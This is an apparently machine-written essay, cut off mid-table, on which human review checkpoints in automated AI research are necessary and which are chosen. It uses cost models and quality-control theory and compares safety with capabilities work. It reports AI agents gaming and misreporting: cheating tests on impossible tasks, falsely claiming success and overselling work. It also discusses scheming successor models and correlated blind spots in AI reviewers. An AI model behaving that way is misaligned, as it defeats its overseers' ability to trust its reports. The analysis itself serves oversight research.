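# Which human checkpoints in automated AI research are necessary, and which are chosen

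## Human checkpoints in automated research and how they limit its speed

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and act over many steps, now do some of the work at each stage. Some of this research is on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Some is on safety, and much of that is on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend and finding out whether it does. In both kinds of research, people still step in at certain points to pick the problem, read the code before it runs, or decide whether a result is good enough to act on.

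A human checkpoint is any point where automated research waits for a person to decide, check or approve something. When agents finish in an hour what used to take a researcher a week, this waiting takes up most of a project's time, so an organisation that wants to go faster has to ask which checkpoints it could do without. If capabilities teams can drop more checkpoints than safety teams can, capabilities research will pull ahead of safety research.

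### One project, from question to decision

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a safety project in enough detail to follow it from one human checkpoint to the next. The researchers wanted agents to find training methods that would correct particular faults in small, openly available language models. One fault was deception, where a model under pressure states something false although it has the right answer.

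The researchers chose the question themselves: ten faults that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. An agent could have made more of that decision. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, splits it into setting a broad area, formulating a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. Fujimura wrote only a sentence or two about the area, let an agent write and rank its own candidate questions, and reported every run. Even instructions that brief may steer most of the work that follows. With no area at all, the agent listed two candidates and finished a small probability calculation in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When the instructions stopped naming computer science and hinted at societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems, compared with none in the previous run. The chosen study changed from workflow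 caches to contaminants in drinking water. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Somebody then has to define success. For each fault, Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) to improve, hid one more from them, and added three general tests to catch methods that damaged the model's other abilities. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

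(new score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark score does not improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project of April 2026 with a similar design, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to this gate, because agents can propose and execute ideas but metrics they can safely pursue are scarce.

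A person can approve compute, the processor time that experiments use, once in advance or repeatedly as the work proceeds. Chen and colleagues fixed the budget in advance at one graphics processor and about 30 minutes of training for each method, and at most 48 hours for a run. *MatHarness* (2026), on an agent system for computational materials science, includes a log in which a person assigned the compute-heavy simulations to a queue that a less demanding model had ranked, approved a set of runs to check that model against the compute-heavy one, and later moved compute away from a low-priority calculation. At a large AI company, compute approval also covers launching a training run and dividing compute among teams, which Chan and colleagues count among high-stakes decisions.

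Code review in the deception project was fully automated, and each method had to pass it before training began. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that also powered the agents, read the method's code. It approved the method only if the training data copied nothing from the agent or a frontier model, contained no benchmark material, and came from no model larger than the one being repaired. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval. Another monitor compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before seeing any results.

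A separate program scored each trained model and ranked the methods, and Chen and colleagues also tested the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and in a set of open-ended simulated conversations. People still had to judge whether a better score meant a more honest model. Agents can also change a study while running it, and a person then has to determine whether the altered study is still valid. *NORA* (2026) describes a research agent for spatial data science that may respond to a missing dataset by switching sources or even reframing the research question.

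The last checkpoint comes when a team acts on the finding. The team may publish it, use the method on a larger model, or include it in an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a model is to be safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines how this checkpoint might change. At first, people would set the targets and assemble the assessment from evidence that agents and humans produce. Later, agents would increasingly assemble it themselves, and people would evaluate it much as a funding body evaluates the output of a grant.

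### Inherent and chosen gates

A gate is inherent at a given date if removing it then would make the result useless, no matter how many errors people tolerate. A gate is chosen if the work would still produce usable results without it, but with a higher error rate or less human authority.

In some research software, the chosen checkpoints are settings. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline that runs from an idea to a finished paper and offers seven modes of human involvement. The fully automatic mode runs without pausing for human input. A lighter supervised mode pauses for literature screening, experiment design and a final quality review, and the strictest mode asks for approval at every stage. Since the pipeline produces a paper in every mode, the pauses are chosen, regardless of how they affect the paper's quality. *Externalization in LLM Agents*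 (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, also treats autonomy as a parameter that an operator can adjust for each task, tool and organisational policy.

A necessary checkpoint can become a chosen one over time. Fujimura notes that in earlier demonstrations of automated research, a person still chose the subfield and picked the most promising output to show. In October 2026, Fujimura's agents went from a broad area to a revised paper in five out of five attempts, with no research input from a person after the start. By then, a person no longer needed to choose the specific question, at least for papers of that standard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar change within the company. Staff once wrote all the code, then handed over snippets, then whole files, then hours of work at a time. Anthropic still lists judgement as a human advantage "for now":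 picking the problems worth working on, deciding whether to believe a result, and knowing when to give up on an approach.

Whether a human checkpoint is necessary depends just as much on what the research is for. AI reviewers from outside Fujimura's system judged the five papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop, so someone who wants workshop papers can choose whether to have humans judge the results. A company deciding whether to release a model needs grounds for relying on a paper, and may have no use for one that nobody has judged.

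Arguments about whether a checkpoint is inherent or chosen usually start from different tolerances for error. Suppose that dropping a review raises the share of wrong results from one in twenty to one in five. A team screening hundreds of small training changes can accept that. A team that has to certify a model, and accepts one mistake in a thousand, will call the same review indispensable. Under the definition above, the review is still chosen, because it is necessary only for as long as the team keeps that standard. A checkpoint is inherent only if removing it makes the result uninformative for its intended purpose. Setting the goal is the clearest case, because agents that nobody has given a goal may do competent work that answers none of their organisation's questions.

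Some checkpoints exist mainly to keep people accountable rather than to catch errors. *NORA* invites human intervention at several stages, partly on the principle that research agents should not bypass accountability and human responsibility. A government might insist that a named person authorise the release of a powerful model even if AI had never made a mistake in assessing one. These checkpoints are also chosen, since the work would be usable without them, but a more accurate AI gives no reason to remove them. They take longer than signing a form because Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and a person who approves a result without reading it does neither. Companies could make such choices visible with what Chan and colleagues call permission lists, which record the actions an AI system may take with each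 level of human approval, including none.

### How much a gate slows a project

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the speed-up of a process when only part of it gets faster. It comes from computing, where the fast part is work that many processors can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of processors and human thought as the part that more agents cannot shorten. Let h be the human share of a project's original duration, also called the serial fraction: the share spent on steps that automation does not speed up. Let a be the speed-up of everything else. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes h for the people and (1 − h)/a for the rest, so the overall speed-up is

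S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

S cannot exceed 1/h, however large a becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI agents in chip design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time. A generator that is 20 times faster then speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. Anthropic has seen the same effect, with human code review becoming the new bottleneck.

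Suppose two hypothetical projects would each take 100 hours without automation, and agents can do the automatable part 50 times faster. The safety project consists of 10 hours of work that inherently requires humans, 20 hours of human review and 70 hours of automatable work. For the capabilities project, the figures are 5, 20 and 75 hours.

| | Safety project | Capabilities project |
|---|---|---|
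| Inherent human work | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Human review | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Automatable work, before automation | 70 hours | 75 hours |
| Automatable work, after automation | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total with review kept | 31.4 hours (about 3.2 times faster) | 26.5 hours (about 3.8 times faster) |
| Total with review dropped | 11.4 hours (about 8.8 times faster) | 6.5 hours (about 15.4 times faster) |

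The two projects move at nearly the same pace when both teams keep their review. If only the capabilities team drops its review, its project speeds up 15.4 times and the safety project 3.2 times, a ratio of almost five to one. If the safety team also drops its review, the ratio falls below two to one. The remaining gap comes from the safety project's five extra hours of inherent work, which no policy change can remove at that date. Faster agents help little if a team keeps its review. Raising their speed from 50 to 500 times that of people increases the reviewed safety project's speed-up only from 3.2 to 3.3.

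The last row of the table departs slightly from Amdahl's formula, which assumes that all the original work still gets done, because dropping a review removes its hours. If an AI reviewer did those 20 hours of checking at 50 times human speed, the speedups would be about 14.5 for capabilities and 8.5 for safety, so giving the review to an AI is nearly as fast as dropping it. These figures don't account for the harm from extra errors, which can easily outweigh the hours saved.

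Adding up the hours for each stage also doesn't show how long a real project will take. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that stages overlap, and that elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. Agents can start the next experiment while a person reads the last one, so the review adds less than its 20 hours to the project. Scheduling can also add delay. If a committee meets on Thursdays and the agents already finish by Wednesday, making the agents faster doesn't shorten the project.

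### Delay and reviewing capacity

Amdahl's formula describes one project. An organisation with cheap agents may prefer to run more projects in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this possibility with Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's. Review then limits how many projects the organisation can complete in that time.

Suppose one reviewer works 40 hours a week and each project needs 20 hours of review. The reviewer can clear two projects a week. If agents deliver ten, the queue grows by eight every week, and the speed of any single project matters little. Hiring four more reviewers stops the queue from growing, because five people can clear all ten. But each project still spends 20 hours under review, unless the review can be split into parts that several people read at once. Without such a split, the safety project in the example still runs only 3.2 times faster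 than before automation.

In the deception project, agents proposed 163 methods in a run of at most two days, or about one every 18 minutes. A person who spent an hour on each would need four working weeks. Human time is also more expensive, since Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic publishing, which it models as a fixed amount of human attention facing a rising rate of claims. It proposes letting AI rerun code and repeat experiments, so that each human hour covers more claims.

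Whether delegating review to AI removes the limit on speed depends on who is accountable for the result. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where losses can be high, assumes that a person is accountable. An AI reviewer's work must then be checked too, as must the work of any further AI checker, until the chain ends with a human whose time is limited. Making the AI more accurate does not settle the matter, because human inspectors tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Chan and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since a company with enough qualified staff may still skip the check to save time or money.

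The timing of a human checkpoint affects how much it delays the work and how much reviewer time it takes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* distinguishes three common patterns. Approval before an action makes the agent wait while a person reviews it. Review after the action takes just as many reviewer hours but may cause little delay, because other work can continue in the meantime. An escalation trigger stops the agent only on a warning sign, such as low confidence or an irreversible step, which reduces both delay and reviewer time if the warning signs are the right ones.

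### Errors that show themselves and errors that do not

Both invented projects include 20 hours of review, but the review may protect against very different things in each, depending on what would happen to an error that the reviewer let through.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so anyone can verify success and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, depends on judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People struggle to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but they recognise one at once. The troublesome tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise,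 are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly sorts research by how easy it is to evaluate. Work that pushes a number up is the easiest, followed by ordinary empirical science and then conceptual work, where people can only think about the answer.

Much of alignment research optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly. For example, a score on an honesty benchmark is a proxy for honesty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks in the deception project are proxies. A proxy gives the agents a well-defined task, but the people who choose the benchmark and those who later interpret the result must still judge how well the score tracks the property.

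A downstream filter is anything that exposes an error after the work is done, without a reviewer, such as a crash, a failed training run or a poor benchmark score. If an agent proposes a faulty change to a training method, the next model will probably do worse, and the team will drop the change without ever having read the code. A silent failure is an error that no downstream filter exposes before others rely on the result. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the cause is just a file name. A research agent writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can see the name, so it may learn that it is being tested and behave well. The program would then run without an error and return a low scheming score.

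Fuzzy tasks and silent failures often go together, but not always. Judging whether a research idea is good is a fuzzy task, yet in capabilities work benchmark results tend to reveal the answer eventually, as Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute observes in an April 2026 note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A crisp task can also fail silently. If test questions leak into the training data, the benchmark score that should have exposed the error goes up instead.

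In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reports that the models of the time oversold their work, left out problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check. A team that stops reviewing such work therefore loses human oversight where agents misreport the most and automatic checks are least likely to catch it.

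## Theory: when dropping a review pays

An organisation deciding whether to keep a review has to weigh the reviewer's time against the losses the review prevents. The comparison can be written as a short formula for chosen gates, where the work would still be usable without the review.

### The cost model

Suppose an agent delivers one output, such as a change to a training method or a finding about a model's behaviour. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, and d the reviewer's detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. Let c be the hours of work the review takes up, including those lost to the delay it causes. If an error goes forward, a downstream filter such as a failed training run catches it with probability b. The organisation loses Lc hours of work if the filter catches the error and Ls hours if the error goes uncaught, which is a silent failure.

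An error that goes forward costs b·Lc + (1 − b)·Ls on average. A review prevents this loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p·d. Review therefore pays when

p·d·[b·Lc + (1 − b)·Ls] > c

The formula assumes that the reviewer and the filter err independently and that false alarms do no harm. It also leaves out the resources needed to correct the errors the reviewer finds.

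In two invented cases, agents are wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1), the reviewer finds 30% of the errors (d = 0.3), a review takes one hour, and an error that the filter catches takes up two. The 30% is a placeholder for the measured rates in a later section, and the low b for safety is an assumption discussed in the next section.

| | Capabilities output | Safety finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a filter catches the error (b) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
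| Loss from a silent failure (Ls) | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| Average loss per error that goes forward | 4.4 hours | 400.4 hours |
| Benefit of reviewing one output | 0.13 hours | 12 hours |
| Cost of reviewing one output | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Cheaper choice | Drop the review | Keep the review |
| Value of Ls at which the choice flips | about 629 hours | about 41 hours |

Even a reviewer who caught every error would save the capabilities team only 0.44 hours per output, so the team would be right to drop the review. With the actual reviewer, the agents would have to be wrong 76% of the time before review saved more time than it took. The safety team should keep reviewing until its agents are wrong less often than about once in 120 outputs.

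The difference in filters between the two cases matters more here than the difference in losses. If a silent failure in capabilities work wasted 500 hours instead of 50, review would save 0.81 hours, still less time than the review takes. If the loss stayed at 50 hours but the filter caught only 20% of errors, review would save 1.21 hours and the team should keep it.

The independence assumption probably overstates the reviewer's value, because mistakes that are easy for a person to spot also tend to crash programs. Suppose the safety reviewer finds 90% of the errors that the filter would have caught anyway, but only 15% of the silent ones. The overall detection rate is still 30%, but the benefit of a review falls from 12 hours to 6. False alarms matter less in this example. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs and each rejection wastes 20 hours, each review loses an average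 of 0.9 hours to false alarms. That is small next to a benefit of 12 hours, though it would change the decision in a closer case.

### Reuse and low detection rates

The loss from a silent failure grows with every project that relies on the false finding. If each such project wastes ten hours, Ls is 40 hours with four projects, and the safety team should skip the review. A fifth project raises Ls to 50 hours, and the team should then do the review. The same effect occurs in manufacturing. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes how a bad part disrupts the line if workers find it at assembly, forces them to take the product apart if they find it at the final test, and may harm customers if nobody finds it.

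A research group can use this to decide when to review. An early finding that nobody else has used has a low Ls, so the group can wait to review it until a second team wants to build on it. This only works if somebody keeps track of who is using which findings.

A review that catches few errors holds up the project for as long as one that catches most of them. In the safety example, 100 reviews take 100 hours and find three of the ten errors, and the seven missed errors still lead to an average loss of 28 hours per output. If the reviewer found only 3% of errors, each review would save an average of 1.2 hours, slightly more than the hour it takes, and reviewing a thousand outputs would stop only three errors.

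Approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence. At a detection rate of 30%, an output that passes review still has a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before. If people reuse approved findings more readily, the review can even increase the damage. Suppose approval raises Ls by half, to 750 hours. The errors that the reviewer misses then cost 42 hours per output, against 40 with no review at all. (More reuse of sound findings would have benefits, which this model leaves out.)

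A team can also buy a higher detection rate with more time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V hours is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If one hour finds 30% of errors, κ is 2.8 hours. The cheapest policy in the safety example is then to review each output for about seven and a half hours, which finds 93% of the errors. The review and the remaining errors together cost about 10 hours per output, compared with 29 for the one-hour review. So the one-hour review, which looked like an easy decision, is far too short.

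Lijo concludes from the same curve that as agents improve, a reviewer who minimises total cost spends less time on each output, while the share of outputs that slip through with an error stays exactly the same. Better agents therefore make the work faster, but they don't make it more reliable until they are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. To reduce errors before then, a team has to make checking easier or give errors more weight.

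The curve assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error, but *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) says that early checks catch conspicuous errors, while deeper errors may require repeating the computation or consulting a specialist. On the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong, a reviewer may spend extra hours and still find nothing.

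### Checking everything, nothing or a sample

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on industrial quality, gave factories a simpler rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. In this rule, k1 is the cost of inspecting one incoming part, and k2 is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

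In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting almost $18 per set.

The cost model reduces to Deming's rule when d = 1 and b = 0. Review is then worth doing when p·Ls > c, where c is k1, the cost of review, and Ls is k2, the loss. But Deming assumes that a final test rejects every product with a bad part, so his k2 is the cost of repair. Setting b = 1 and treating k2 as Lc would give the same formula. A safety team that uses the rule has to replace the repair cost with the loss from an error that no test catches.

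Under Deming's assumptions, inspecting a sample of parts never beats the better of inspecting all of them or none. The error rate is already known, and inspecting one part provides no information about the next, so if inspecting one part saves money, inspecting every part does too.

Reviewing a sample of outputs can be better than reviewing all or none of them when the outputs share a cause of error. Suppose 50 safety findings all depend on one evaluation script, and there is a 10% chance that the script is faulty and all 50 are wrong. If a reviewer notices the fault in any one finding, the team can correct the rest. Reviewing none of the findings leaves an expected loss of about 2,000 hours, and reviewing all of them takes 50 hours. The expected total is lowest, at about 21 hours, when the team reviews 18 findings, which takes 18 hours and leaves an expected loss of about 3. This assumes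 that each review gives an independent chance of noticing the fault. If the reviewer can't recognise that kind of fault, reading more findings will not help.

Teams also need samples because they rarely know the error rate. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) objects that Deming's rule requires an accurate value of p, which a company can get only by inspecting. The rate may also drift, so the company has to keep measuring it. The downstream cost is just as hard to estimate, and Puntel expects analysts to overestimate it, so full inspection becomes the habit. Deming's rule allows for some of this, because "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable, as SPC for Excel stresses.

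Showing that a review is unnecessary can take a long time. Lijo calculates that if auditors find every error, the number of consecutive clean audits a team needs for 95% confidence is about three divided by the error rate it is willing to accept. To show that errors are rarer than 0.85%, it would need 352. Reviewers who miss most errors need many more, because they may have overlooked errors in the work they passed. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, the safety team in the example would need about 1,200 clean reviews before it could justify stopping, and the capabilities team would need 12.

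Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer works from the wrong error rate. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and some briefs contained one planted error. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it behaved much as Deming would advise. It checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything as the error rate rose from 2% to 5%.

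Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later damage. A warning that the 3% figure was unverified made little difference. The experiment used a single reviewer model, with the time lost to checking and to errors written into its instructions, so it doesn't predict how people would behave. But it shows how a sensible rule can fail when the error rate comes from an unreliable source. Greenblatt's report that agents oversell their work suggests that their own accounts would be unreliable in this way.

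### What checking costs when output is cheap

So far we have counted a review as one hour of a reviewer's time. That is reasonable for a reviewer with time to spare, but a busy reviewer who checks one output has to leave another unchecked. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) estimates that a 30-fold speed-up in AI research could require at least 30 times as many hours of review and oversight. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each hour of their time becomes more valuable, and some reviews that used to be worth doing no longer are.

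In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) works out the consequences for academic papers, which a reader can ignore, trust or verify. Verifying beats trusting when the chance that the paper is wrong, times the damage it would then do, exceeds the cost of checking. If the check finds only some errors, the expected damage is multiplied by the detection rate, which gives the cost model with b = 0. Verifying beats ignoring when the chance that the paper is right, times its value, exceeds the cost of checking. Readers therefore ignore papers by authors with poor reputations, verify those by authors with middling reputations and trust those by authors with good ones.

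As writing takes less effort, papers multiply, readers' attention becomes scarcer, and this middle band narrows from both sides. When writing takes no effort, readers verify a vanishing share of papers and go by reputation alone. If a wrong paper does twice as much harm as a right one does good, they use the work of anyone who is right more than two-thirds of the time. For a lab with many agents, the equivalent would be to trust whichever agent has the best record and stop checking it. Kuhle finds that the band widens again only if the effort of checking a paper falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing one.

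*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, uses this comparison to judge whether a tool is worth buying. Even with full review, a tool is worth buying if checking its output takes much less effort than producing it, as when it copies fields out of documents. In work that depends on judgement, checking may take nearly as much effort as deciding, and then the tool is not worth buying. Lijo gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If experts reviewed every output, even instant AI work could speed up the job by a factor of only 3.7.

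A company may also drop a review because somebody else would bear the loss from errors. In the safety example, the review is not worth doing for the company once it expects to bear less than about 8% of the 500-hour loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this incentive across the whole economy. In the model, AI gets cheaper with computing power, while verification depends on scarce human time and experience. Where a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, firms have an incentive to deploy the unverified work and leave others with part of the risk. The paper recommends liability rules that make firms bear more of that risk.

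In that model, the cost of verification rises with the time it takes to learn the true outcome, because whoever signs off remains exposed until then. The delay also raises Ls, since more people will have used a false finding by the time anyone discovers it. Slow feedback therefore increases both the value and the cost of review. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether an expert can recognise the error without waiting for the outcome. Catalini and colleagues accordingly let experience reduce the cost of verification.

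An AI working at 50 times human speed can do a one-hour review in 0.02 hours. Even the capabilities team should then keep the review, because its benefit of 0.13 hours exceeds the time it takes. This holds as long as the AI finds at least 5% of the errors. However, the reviewing AI may have the same blind spots as the agent that did the work. Catalini and colleagues warn that the savings could produce false confidence, as more work passes review but less of it is sound. In the cost model, shared blind spots lower d for exactly the errors that the agents make.

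Kuhle shows how strong this effect can be across a literature. Suppose independent papers on a yes-or-no question are right 80% of the time, and all papers written with one AI give that AI's answer. The majority view remains reliable as long as the AI-written papers are less than 37.5% of the total. If the same AI also referees and accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit drops to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, most published papers give the AI's answer even when none were written with its help.

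### Why a dropped review may be hard to restore

The cost model treats the detection rate as fixed, so a team that dropped a review could bring it back whenever conditions changed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains why that may fail. In its model, an organisation detects errors using basic evidence, human checking skill and an automated checker. The skill fades unless people practise or train, and both cost money.

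More evidence of any kind improves detection, but with diminishing returns. A better automated checker therefore leaves less for skilled people to add while the checker is working. The organisation responds by paying for less practice, even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers, then took the checkers away.

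| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, which is sensible on average but leaves it badly exposed when the checker fails. Its staff then do little better than people without the specialised training, who would find about 13% of errors. Over a long period in which the checker sometimes works and sometimes fails, the organisation still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest checker (8.8% against 15.0%).

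Retraining takes effect too late to help at the start. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training has no effect for four periods. An organisation must start with a skill level of 1.372 to stay above the required level of 1 throughout the wait. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.729 by the last decision before the new training takes effect.

A team that drops human review altogether loses this practice in the same way. In the safety example, if the reviewer's detection rate fell from 30% to 10% through lack of practice, restoring review would still be worthwhile, but it would save 4 hours per output instead of 12. This is another reason to keep reviewing a sample, which keeps people in practice as well as measuring the error rate.

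The evidence that people lose such skills comes from other professions. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort might explain part of the drop. American regulators already require licensed nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of this establishes that people lose such skills in AI research.

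Their result also assumes that skill and automation are substitutes. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, so a team using one might have good reason to invest more in its reviewers. Well-designed exercises could replace the practice that routine work used to provide.

Catalini and colleagues worry about where new reviewers will come from. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior tasks also removes training for its future experts. They suggest realistic simulations as a substitute, but these would take extra time, whereas firms currently get the training as a by-product of ordinary work.

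A lab could test whether its reviewers are losing their skill by planting known errors in analyses it has already verified. The errors Gan and Gan suggest for AI research are test data that has leaked into the training set, an unsuitable statistical test and a reversed sign. Reviewers would look for the errors with and without their automated tools. The lab would count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Repeating the test every few months would reveal a decline before the lab had to depend on those reviewers, but only for the kinds of error it had planted.

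## Theory: does safety research need human judgement that capabilities research can skip?

In the cost model, the safety team kept its review and the capabilities team dropped it largely because a downstream filter was assumed, using invented numbers, to catch 95% of errors in capabilities work but only 20% in safety work. Alignment researchers disagree about whether the real gap is that wide, and about whether a human reviewer would catch what the filter misses.

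### Why safety errors might stay hidden

Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case for a wide gap. They imagine a company that builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent helps people with the research meant to make its successor safe. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next one. They focus on the case in which nobody cheats but the assessment is still confident and wrong. They therefore assume that the first agent is not scheming and does not sabotage the work, and they set aside the case in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution.

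The argument starts with how easily each kind of research can measure what it cares about. A capabilities team can usually measure what it wants to improve easily, so it can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. A safety team wants to know whether an advanced model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but it cannot safely give the model that chance to find out. It therefore has to rely on proxies, such as benchmarks, signals inside the network and tests on weaker, safer models.

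Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the model itself. No single experiment is likely to settle this, so somebody also has to combine many results whose uncertainties overlap. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. Their evidence is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers are wrong.

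Physicists did correct the mistake, because they kept testing ideas and building on the ones that survived. This works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology, where they are harder to test. In alignment, deploying the model may be the test that exposes an over-optimistic assessment, and if the model is dangerous, the correction may come too late. Most of the argument depends on that last point. If a company could deploy a model, discover that its assessment was wrong and recover, errors in safety research would be much like errors in any other science.

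### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers face the same difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to find.

One is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss. Another is that agents make mistakes a human researcher would be unlikely to make, like the file name that gave away the scheming test. Reviewers have no habit of looking for such mistakes, though this one is trivial to fix. Models can also recognise an author from subtle clues, so a test might reveal its purpose through clues that no reviewer would think to check.

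Research by agents is also more correlated than human research, because copies of a model share weights and training data and so tend to repeat each other's mistakes. This problem gets worse as an assessment draws on more papers, because the overlaps between them can become more complex. Finally, the case for a superintelligent system's safety may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, in which case no human reviewer could find an error in them.

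The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures are evidence that agents misreport their work but don't show that reviewers miss it. The claim that AI systems will produce arguments beyond human understanding is a prediction about future systems. Optimisation pressure is the most troubling reason for anyone who relies on a human checkpoint, because training agents on a reviewer's approval would make that reviewer less likely to detect their errors.

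People who know that AI-made research is unreliable may give it less weight. A company might treat a million AI-written papers as if they were a few thousand human ones, in which case poor quality would slow the company down without making it overconfident. This is reasonable to expect when nobody is in a hurry to release a model. But it works only if people know roughly how much less weight to give the research, which is hard to know when many papers share the same errors.

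### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate shared errors with an example in which one agent writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten depend on the same unnoticed assumption, perhaps that the persona selection model, a theory of how agents behave, is correct. Each paper can be right within its stated uncertainty while the combined estimate of the risk is far too low.

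Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, which means odds of 1 to 4. Each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. There is a probability q that the shared assumption is false, and in that case the papers would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. After n papers, the odds that the model is scheming are

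(1/4) × [q + (1 − q)/3^n]

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
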